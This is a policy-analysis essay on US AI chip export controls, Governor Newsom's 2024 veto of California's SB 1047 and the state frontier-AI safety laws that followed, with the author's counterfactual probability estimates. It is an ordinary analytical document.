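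Nvidia has since adopted part of the idea voluntarily. On 30 November it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its software to check where the chips are.

Both parties now want more done to keep chips out of China. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said of chips reaching China that the "door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, profit at the expense of national security. Both statements are in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Congress has also gone beyond statements by increasing funding for officers at US embassies who look for smuggled chips. There were eight last year, and the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026.

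### A lasting constituency or the president's choice

The controls may have survived because they created a constituency that now defends them. The Treasury's change of side and the House committee's decision to embarrass an administration of its chairman's own party both support this explanation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that limits on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's lead. In August 2025 Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version of its next chip, the B300. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, said that even at half its performance the B300 would have beaten the H100. More than a year later, the H200 was still the most advanced chip Nvidia could sell there.

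Republicans in Congress already wanted tougher controls before the 2022 rule, but the rule gave them something specific to defend. It also gave them a source of information, because companies have to apply for a licence and Congress can demand the records. If Trump had abolished the licence requirement for the H200 instead of relaxing it, the committee would have had no list of 879,000 approved chips to publish.

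The rival explanation is that the controls survive only while the president wants them. Trump dropped the diffusion rule, reversed his own ban on the H20 and moved to allow sales of the H200, all without a vote in Congress. He has never tried to remove the limits on chipmaking equipment or the general licence requirement. His administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommended new restrictions on components for chipmaking machines, and in August it required Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix to obtain individual licences to supply their own factories in China. The survival of those parts under Trump is therefore weak evidence that they would last under a president who opposed them.

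Lutnick's delays don't fit either explanation well, because one department held up tighter curbs that both Congress and the president wanted. Overall, the evidence suggests that defenders of the controls can make them hard to abolish and can exploit a scandal, but can't determine which chips the president allows. The second explanation accounts better for which chips he allows.

### How much of the 2022 choice remains

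The author's estimates below are on a scale from 0 (Chinese buyers face no more restriction than they did before October 2022) to 1 (policy is at least as strict as it was in that month).

| Part of the 2022 choice | Position in December 2026 | Still constraining policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on advanced AI chips | Licences possible up to the H200; newer chips barred | 0.4–0.7 |
| Limits on chipmaking equipment | In force, and wider than in 2022 | 0.9–1 |
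| Licence requirement and its reach abroad | In force, and extended to remote access | 0.9–1 |

The range for the chip ban is wide because there are two reasonable ways to measure it. China can now buy, under licence, chips as powerful as those the 2022 rule was meant to stop, and someone who judges the ban by that will choose a figure near 0.4. Someone who compares the H200 with Nvidia's latest products, or counts deliveries, will choose one nearer 0.7.

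If the chip ban counts for half of the 2022 choice and the other two parts for a quarter each, the total is between

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.65

and

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.85.

The weights are a matter of judgment, and anyone who cares only about access to chips should use the first row alone.

The officials who wrote the 2022 rule also don't deserve credit for all of that 0.65 to 0.85. The equipment limits have lasted best, but they were very probably coming anyway. The ban on AI chips depended more on who was in office, and a later president found it the easiest part to change.

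## Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047

The final decision on SB 1047 was Governor Gavin Newsom's alone, whereas the chip controls came out of more than a year of argument among government departments. California's legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, and Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. If he did neither, it would become law without his signature.

### What the bill required

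State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices.

The cost test protected smaller companies. A developer paying $1 for every 10^18 operations would reach both limits, 10^26 operations and $100 million, at once. If prices halved, the developer could use twice as many operations before the bill applied. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computation limit every year, but the $100 million would have risen only with inflation. The bill also covered companies that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

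The developers' duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill also counted harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

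Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. The developer would also have had to write a safety plan describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a version without trade secrets and other sensitive details. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that let anyone download its model would not have had to shut down the copies on other people's computers.

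SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have protected employees who reported violations or dangers, and required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

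The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over violations. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that would be up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one, plus any damages. If a violation caused no such harm or threat, the Attorney General could seek a court order requiring the developer to comply, but not those penalties. The developer's basic duty was to take "reasonable care", so a disaster alone would not have proved a violation.

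### A weaker bill by August

The spring version of the bill required more. In April, CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reported that developers would have to make a "positive safety determination", judging a model safe before they started training it. The Chamber called the bill's requirements infeasible and said that the federal government was already the right body to deal with the issue. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version would also have created a state body to oversee the development of powerful models.

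LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions from 5 and 20 June, 3 July, and 19 and 22 August. The amendments removed the requirement to judge a model safe before training. In August Wiener accepted several changes that the AI company Anthropic had asked for. He dropped the proposed regulator, leaving a nine-member board with a smaller role, and removed perjury charges for false statements to the state. He also restricted the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

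Much of the opposition began before the August amendments. On 9 August, CalChamber (2024) listed as opponents a coalition of business groups, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and academics from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. The amendments met some of their objections, but the campaign against the bill continued.

### Why a large majority could not save it

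The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting, according to LegiScan's *Votes*. Kris Yotam Wiki's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. FastDemocracy's page of the same title also records 48 votes in favour, but a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15. Both versions add up to 64, so one member probably switched from yes to no after the first count.

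Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote in May to nine while the bill was getting weaker. At least one of the nine had voted yes in May, when only one senator voted no and seven did not vote.

An override needed two-thirds of each house's full membership, or 27 of the 40 senators and 54 of the 80 Assembly members. If everyone who had supported the bill voted to override, the Senate would have had three votes more than it needed, but the Assembly would have been six short. Supporters would have had to win over six more Assembly members from among the 16 who had not voted and those who had voted no.

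To override the veto, the bill's supporters would also have had to keep their own side together, and some members may have voted yes only because they expected a veto. Most legislators were Democrats, like Newsom, and an override would have meant breaking publicly with a governor who decided the fate of their other bills. Their regular session had ended on 31 August, and many were campaigning for the November elections. The legislature had not overridden a governor since around 1980, during Jerry Brown's first period in office. FastDemocracy's last entry for SB 1047, dated 29 September, lists consideration of the veto as still pending in the Senate.

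### The campaign to influence Newsom

Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill, and Google lobbied against it. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress as Wiener did in the state Senate, called the bill "ill informed", according to *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a Transformer opinion piece in favour of the bill. Representatives Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna also criticised the bill.

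Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against SB 1047 and hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom. Ron Conway, an investor close to Newsom and Pelosi, reportedly lobbied hard against it too. He had stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, which took different sides on the bill.

Anthropic considered the amended bill good on balance, and its co-founder Jack Clark later called the final version "not perfect" but a promising first step. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. So did a group of current and former employees of leading AI companies, whom the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes at the start. More than 125 people from the entertainment industry, including Mark Hamill, Pedro Pascal and J.J. Abrams,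 signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. In September more than 4,000 supporters phoned the governor's office.

The opponents had better personal access to Newsom. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* describes some of these connections. Google's founders were guests at his 2008 wedding. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, each gave over $100,000 to his campaign to defeat a recall. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state government in the first half of 2024, but that covered dozens of other policies too, so it is a poor measure of their effort against this bill.

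### September 2024

On 17 September Newsom spoke at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Fortune (2024) reported that, on stage with Benioff, Newsom worried about the bill's "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", where developers publish their models for others to use and modify. He had listened backstage at an AI conference as two leaders in the field argued over whether he should sign the bill. He told the Los Angeles Times that one said "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not".

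*California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024), a briefing published the next day, notes that Newsom said he had not made up his mind. He also told the Los Angeles Times that the decision on such a bill depends on "who the last person on the call was". If he meant that literally, the order of a few phone calls could have decided the outcome. But a governor with friends and donors on both sides has good reason to sound persuadable, so that neither side feels ignored.

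The "chilling effect" remark made bettors less confident that SB 1047 would become law. The implied chance on the prediction market Polymarket fell that day from 46 to 20 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill. Struct lists 519 traders and $554,000 in volume for the contract, which would have paid out if the bill became law by any route, including a veto override.

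In a second market, *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, the odds at one point were 77 percent for a veto, 17 percent for a signature and 6 percent for letting the deadline pass, which would also have made the bill law. The market's implied chance of the bill becoming law was therefore 23 percent, close to Polymarket's price after the remark. But traders on one site can see the prices on the other, so the two estimates may not be independent.

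Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, said that after the "chilling effect" remark the veto was obvious to everyone paying attention and that the markets had been wrong throughout. He said this after the veto, so hindsight may have influenced him. Still, a market measures outsiders' uncertainty, and Newsom may have privately decided well before 17 September.

Newsom's general veto record is less informative. He vetoes roughly one in seven of the bills he receives, but traders already put the chance of a veto at more than half before he spoke, because few bills face opposition from both the state's largest companies and its most prominent members of Congress.

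Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, the day before the deadline. In his veto message, he argued that the bill might give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings or for important decisions, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he rejected the argument that California should leave AI regulation to the federal government. The same day, he announced that three experts would help the state develop safeguards. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047.

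### Conviction, ambition or pressure

The complaint about small models is hard to accept as Newsom's real reason. His office also said the bill fell short of a "comprehensive solution" (Crouse, 2024, *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). But less than two weeks earlier he had worried about the bill's effect on open-source developers, and a bill that covered smaller models would have affected far more of them. Mowshowitz looked for people who believed the explanation and found only Ball, who believed parts of it.

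Newsom could still have vetoed the bill out of conviction. He signed 18 AI bills that year, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, and many concerned particular uses, such as deepfakes in elections. That fits the veto message's argument for regulating how people use AI instead of how companies build it. He had also admired the technology industry for decades. In a 2013 book he described his dismay at learning that Estonia was ahead of San Francisco in putting government services online.

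Newsom's handling of another technology bill counts against this explanation. When he vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that weekend, he said he had offered several amendments that its supporters had not accepted. He made no similar claim in his SB 1047 message, even though legislators were still amending that bill on 22 August. He had months to ask for a different threshold if that was his main objection.

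Political ambition is harder to test because it could have pushed him either way. Newsom could not run for governor again, and many people expected him to run for president. In a poll whose wording Ball had helped to make neutral, 62 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. A candidate thinking about voters would have signed it, though one thinking about donors and party leaders might have vetoed it, assuming few voters would remember. Ball suggested that Newsom vetoed the bill on a Sunday when the San Francisco 49ers were playing so that fewer people would notice, but the deadline was only a day away, so he had few other dates available.

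Industry opposition did not always stop Newsom from signing bills. In 2024 he signed a limit on "addictive feeds" for minors, although a trade group representing Meta, Google and Amazon opposed it. In 2022 he signed online privacy rules for children, which a technology association then sued to block. However, companies find it harder to campaign publicly against protecting children than against rules for hypothetical disasters.

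Mowshowitz found no substantial movement in the share prices of companies such as Nvidia on the day the bill's chances fell, or on the first trading day after the veto. This is weak evidence that investors did not expect SB 1047 to cost these companies much. Companies may still have lobbied hard against the bill to discourage more expensive laws.

These explanations overlap. Newsom had been friends with technology founders since long before the bill, so its opponents were telling him things he was already inclined to believe. The author thinks this sympathy, reinforced by the lobbying and by senior Democrats, explains the veto better than Newsom's stated reason does. Ambition may also have contributed, but no public evidence shows that it was decisive.

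Records from the governor's office could help show whether Newsom acted from conviction, pressure or ambition. If state agencies or his own staff had advised a veto before the heaviest lobbying began, and for the reasons he later gave, the case for conviction would be much stronger. If his staff had drafted a signing statement in mid-September and dropped it after calls from Pelosi or Conway, that would suggest pressure. The best evidence of ambition would be notes from political advisers weighing the bill's effect on a presidential campaign. Newsom's signing of SB 53, a milder AI safety law, in 2025 is less helpful because the bill was different and the industry's attitude had changed.

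### What it would have taken

The smallest change is that Newsom signs the bill or lets the deadline pass. Either would certainly have made the bill law, so dependence is 1 for that outcome. The author estimates the chance of this change, as seen from early September, at 0.25 to 0.5. The top of the range is a little above Polymarket's price before the Dreamforce remark, and the bottom allows for the possibility that Newsom had already decided to veto the bill.

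It is less certain that SB 1047's main duties would still have been in force at the start of 2026 if Newsom had signed it, and the author estimates that outcome's dependence on the veto at 0.65 to 0.9. Companies might have challenged the law in court or persuaded the legislature to weaken it. By early October 2024, a federal judge had already blocked one of the deepfake laws Newsom had signed the month before.

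Pelosi could easily have stayed silent because SB 1047 was a state bill, although it affected an industry important to her district. The author puts nearness at 0.15 to 0.35. Her silence would have removed the bill's most influential opponent in Newsom's party, but OpenAI, Meta, the investors and several of her colleagues would still have opposed it, so dependence is only 0.05 to 0.15.

Wiener could also have cut the bill further, for example by removing the shutdown duty and most of the liability while keeping the published safety plans. He had already made large concessions, but Anthropic and the bill's other supporters wanted a way to check that companies followed their plans. The author puts nearness at 0.15 to 0.35. Newsom would probably have signed such a bill, since he signed another that year that required developers to publish information about their training data. Dependence is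 0.5 to 0.75, but the outcome here is only some safety law for the largest models in 2024, which is weaker than SB 1047.

Another Democrat as governor is harder to imagine. Newsom won comfortably in 2018 and 2022 and easily survived the 2021 recall vote. The change would most likely have come from Newsom leaving early, perhaps for a post in Washington, and Lieutenant Governor Eleni Kounalakis taking over. The author puts the nearness of any such change at 0.05 to 0.15.

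A different Democrat might not have had Newsom's long friendships in the industry or his presidential prospects, and would have faced a popular bill that most Democratic legislators supported. But the same companies, donors and members of Congress would have lobbied for a veto. Democratic governors elsewhere were also wary of AI laws that year. A veto threat stopped a broad AI bill in Connecticut, and Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one with reservations. The author estimates a probability of 0.35 to 0.6 that another Democrat would have let SB 1047 become law. This is higher than the general range of 0.1 to 0.4 for a replacement from the same party, because traders gave Newsom himself a nearly even chance of letting the bill become law until he spoke at Dreamforce.

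| What changes | Outcome | Nearness | Dependence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom signs or lets the deadline pass | SB 1047 becomes law | 0.25–0.5 | 1 | 0.25–0.5 |
| Newsom signs or lets the deadline pass | Main duties in force at the start of 2026 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.65–0.9 | 0.16–0.45 |
| Pelosi stays silent | SB 1047 becomes law | 0.15–0.35 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Wiener cuts the bill further | A weaker safety law in 2024 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.08–0.26 |
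| Another Democrat is governor | SB 1047 becomes law | 0.05–0.15 | 0.35–0.6 | 0.02–0.09 |

The chance that someone other than Newsom would have been governor and signed SB 1047 is small, mainly because Newsom was so secure in office. Another governor would have been about as likely to sign the bill as to veto it.

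## The state AI laws that followed the veto

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed another safety bill by Scott Wiener, which regulates developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a similar bill that December, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a third in July 2026. The veto may have determined when state regulation of these developers began and what the rules require, but it didn't prevent regulation for long.

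### The experts' report

Newsom announced an expert group on the day of the veto, and it published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) bases its principles on "an ethos of trust but verify". It emphasises disclosure and reporting by developers, and also recommends independent evaluation.

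Wiener amended his new bill, SB 53, the following month to include some of the report's findings. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for this. But the report probably mattered more to Newsom than to Wiener, who already wanted California to regulate AI. Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, and he now had a set of principles from experts he had chosen.

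### What SB 53 kept and dropped

According to a Senate analysis published by the California Legislature (2025), SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish. The law protects whistleblowers and revives SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

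SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 because it covered only the largest models, yet SB 53 uses the same computation threshold. The revenue test makes SB 53's heaviest duties narrower than SB 1047's in one respect, because a start-up with billions from investors but few sales could spend far more than $100 million on training a model and still be exempt.

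An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law therefore followed the experts' advice on disclosure but left out most of the outside checking.

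The Senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It had passed SB 1047 by 30 to 9. The much weaker bill won almost the same support, so the concessions probably did more to satisfy Newsom and the industry than to win over senators.

### New York copies California's text

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. The original version applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after the legislature agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained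 that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

Legislators then replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with California's, and Hochul signed the amended act on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes two of the main changes. The $500 million revenue test replaced the old definition of a large developer, and the maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

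New York went further than California in one way, by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules for frontier developers (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Wiener had dropped a similar regulator from SB 1047 in August 2024 while trying to save the bill.

### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, largely follows the California law but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "a significant new obligation with no analog in California or New York law". SB 1047 had included a similar audit requirement.

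Auditors in Illinois must have access to all the materials they reasonably need. They must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose their own conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a high-level summary. The audit is mainly a check on compliance, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its safety framework without judging the framework adequate.

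The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported it. Leading companies offer their models nationwide, so those based in California can't easily avoid the bill's audit requirement, which their own state has never enacted.

### California prepares for audits without requiring any

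In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills about the auditors themselves. One of them, SB 813, gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law puts into effect one of the expert report's primary recommendations.

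That is only partly true. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Legislators also dropped a seven-member state commission that an earlier version would have created.

AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not offer or carry out the audits the measure covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, such as negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it.

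The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations had given a reason for settling these questions first. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they called the existing supply of AI auditors and standards "virtually non-existent". The groups oppose much AI regulation, but their concern is reasonable. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, and its first audits are due a year before California has to open its register.

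### What returned and what did not

SB 1047 would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, since most California laws start in the January after the governor signs them. The table's last column gives the delay between the date each duty would have begun under SB 1047 and its first start date in any state.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | What became of it |
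|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same tests as California | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | Returned, with revenue replacing cost |
| Safety plan | Written, followed and published | Written, followed and published | Similar to California | Similar to California, from 2028 | Returned 12 months later |
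| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services | Required | Within 72 hours | Returned 12 months later |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Returning 24 months later, in Illinois |
| Ability to shut down models | Required | None | None | None | Has not returned |
| Liability for unsafe models | Duty of reasonable care; ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | No such duty or ban | No such duty or ban | No such duty or ban | Has not returned |
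| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Returned in a smaller form |
| Start date | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 12 months later |

SB 1047's shutdown duty and release ban would have been in force for 23 months by December 2026. No state has revived the bill's customer checks for cloud companies either.

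The penalties differ more than they appear to in the table. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, a first violation of SB 1047 could have cost $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum of $1 million. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. But SB 1047 reserved its large penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, California can fine a company for failing to publish its safety framework even if nobody has been hurt.

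The new laws mostly regulate what developers disclose and whether they keep their commitments. SB 1047 would also have let the state argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fairly describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53 but understates this difference.

### Three states or one?

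Three states passed similar laws within ten months, which suggests that pressure for regulation was strong enough to produce rules whatever Newsom did in 2024. The pressure extended to Republican-governed Utah, where the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection from large AI developers. A House committee approved his bill without dissent. In Connecticut, a veto threat stopped an effort to pass a broad AI law in 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont signed a similar law in 2026, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

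However, these laws are not independent of one another. Wiener wrote SB 1047, and after Newsom vetoed it he wrote the less strict SB 53. New York replaced much of its own text with California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled in significant part on California's and New York's. Even Fiefia's bill used the same thresholds as SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

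New York's legislators very probably started from the vetoed SB 1047 when they wrote the original RAISE Act. It had the same two thresholds, and its maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million match what SB 1047 would have set for a model that cost $100 million to train.

The reply is right about the texts, but it doesn't address the question about the veto. California would have had rules in 2025 if Newsom had signed SB 1047, and it had them in 2026 despite his veto. State rules existed either way, even if lawmakers in New York and Illinois contributed no original ideas. Independence matters for whether any state would have acted if Wiener had never proposed SB 1047, and whether New York or Illinois would have acted if Newsom had also vetoed SB 53.

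Because other states copied California, the veto may have affected their laws too. If SB 1047 had become law, New York and Illinois might have copied its shutdown duty and liability rules instead of SB 53's milder text. Hochul's objections to the original RAISE Act suggest that she would have resisted, but a California law already in force might have weakened her complaint that the duties were vague.

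Records of Hochul's negotiations with the legislature would help most in judging how independently of California New York acted. If she was willing to sign some version before SB 53 passed, New York was moving on its own. It depended on Newsom's second decision if her staff was preparing a veto until California supplied a text the industry could accept. For Illinois, drafts of a bill or requests for one from before September 2025 would be useful. It would also help to know whether legislators in either state were planning such laws before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024.

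Utah will provide another test of the argument from shared pressure. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he plans to bring the bill back. If it passes despite opposition from a president of his own party, the argument will look stronger. The bill's failure in 2026 shows that wide support was not enough to pass such a law in every state.

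### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by passing a federal law. The closest it has come to doing so on AI was a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Hardly any senators wanted to be seen defending it at the end, but that doesn't mean 99 of them approved of state regulation, because many probably joined the winning side once the moratorium's defeat was clear.

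President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of the funding from a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override some state AI laws.

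Neither an executive order nor an agency's policy statement can repeal a state law. No court had ruled on the arguments behind them by the end of November 2026, but states may give way before a court decides. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado's governor had doubted the original law from the start, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

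In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have suspended state laws for three years. In return, federally licensed auditors would have checked large developers twice a year, more often than Illinois requires. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states opposed the suspension, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state rules in court.

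In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, so even this bill could undo most of what the states have done since the veto. Its effect on the existing laws might depend on how courts interpret "new".

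Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the clause into a "floor" that would override only weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the change.

Companies argue that they need one national standard. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The case is also weaker for frontier developers than for companies that face many unrelated state rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", but *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the similar laws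 in California, New York and Illinois have created a national standard in practice. A developer that prepares for the Illinois audit will already have done much of what the other two states require, although New York's new office could still add different rules.

From January, a bill that only cancels state laws would have to pass a Democratic House. A Democratic bill that protects stricter state laws would need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto it. Deadlock seems likely and would leave the state laws in force. The author sees a 3% to 12% chance that Congress or the courts will cancel the main duties in all three laws by the end of 2027 without equally strict federal duties to replace them.

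### Date, form and existence

The nearness of Newsom signing SB 1047 or letting it become law remains 0.25 to 0.5. The chance that he would also veto SB 53, judged from early September 2025, is low because the bill followed much of the expert report he had asked for. All the ranges are the author's own estimates.

| Outcome to explain | What changes | Nearness | Dependence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
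| Date: no state rules for frontier developers in force before 2026 | SB 1047 becomes law | 0.25–0.5 | 0.8–0.95 | 0.2–0.48 |
| Form: no shutdown duty or release ban in force in any state at the end of 2026 | SB 1047 becomes law | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.8 | 0.13–0.4 |
| Existence: at least one state has enacted rules that still stand at the end of 2026 | SB 1047 becomes law | 0.25–0.5 | 0.02–0.1 | 0.01–0.05 |
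| Existence: at least one state has enacted rules that still stand at the end of 2026 | Newsom also vetoes SB 53 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.2–0.45 | 0.01–0.09 |

Newsom's veto had the most effect on when state AI rules began to apply. SB 1047's first duties would have applied within about three months of his signature, and only a quick court order could have stopped them. The veto had less effect on what the rules required, because companies would have had two years to challenge the shutdown duty and the release ban or lobby to weaken them. It had almost no effect on whether state rules existed at the end of 2026. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, there would have been no state rules by then only if a court or Congress had struck it down and nobody had replaced it.

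The range for a second veto is wider because the estimate depends on how independently of California the other states acted. The figure should be near 0.2 if New York would have found its own compromise, and near 0.45 if Hochul needed California's text.

California's AI law may still change. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the legislature can then send his successor a bill with provisions from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, such as compulsory audits or the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

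## The foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

No one person could have vetoed the EU AI Act the way Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no rules for foundation models. In November 2023, with a deadline weeks away, the three largest member states tried to keep binding rules for these models out of the law. They failed, but the final rules are weaker than the ones they opposed.

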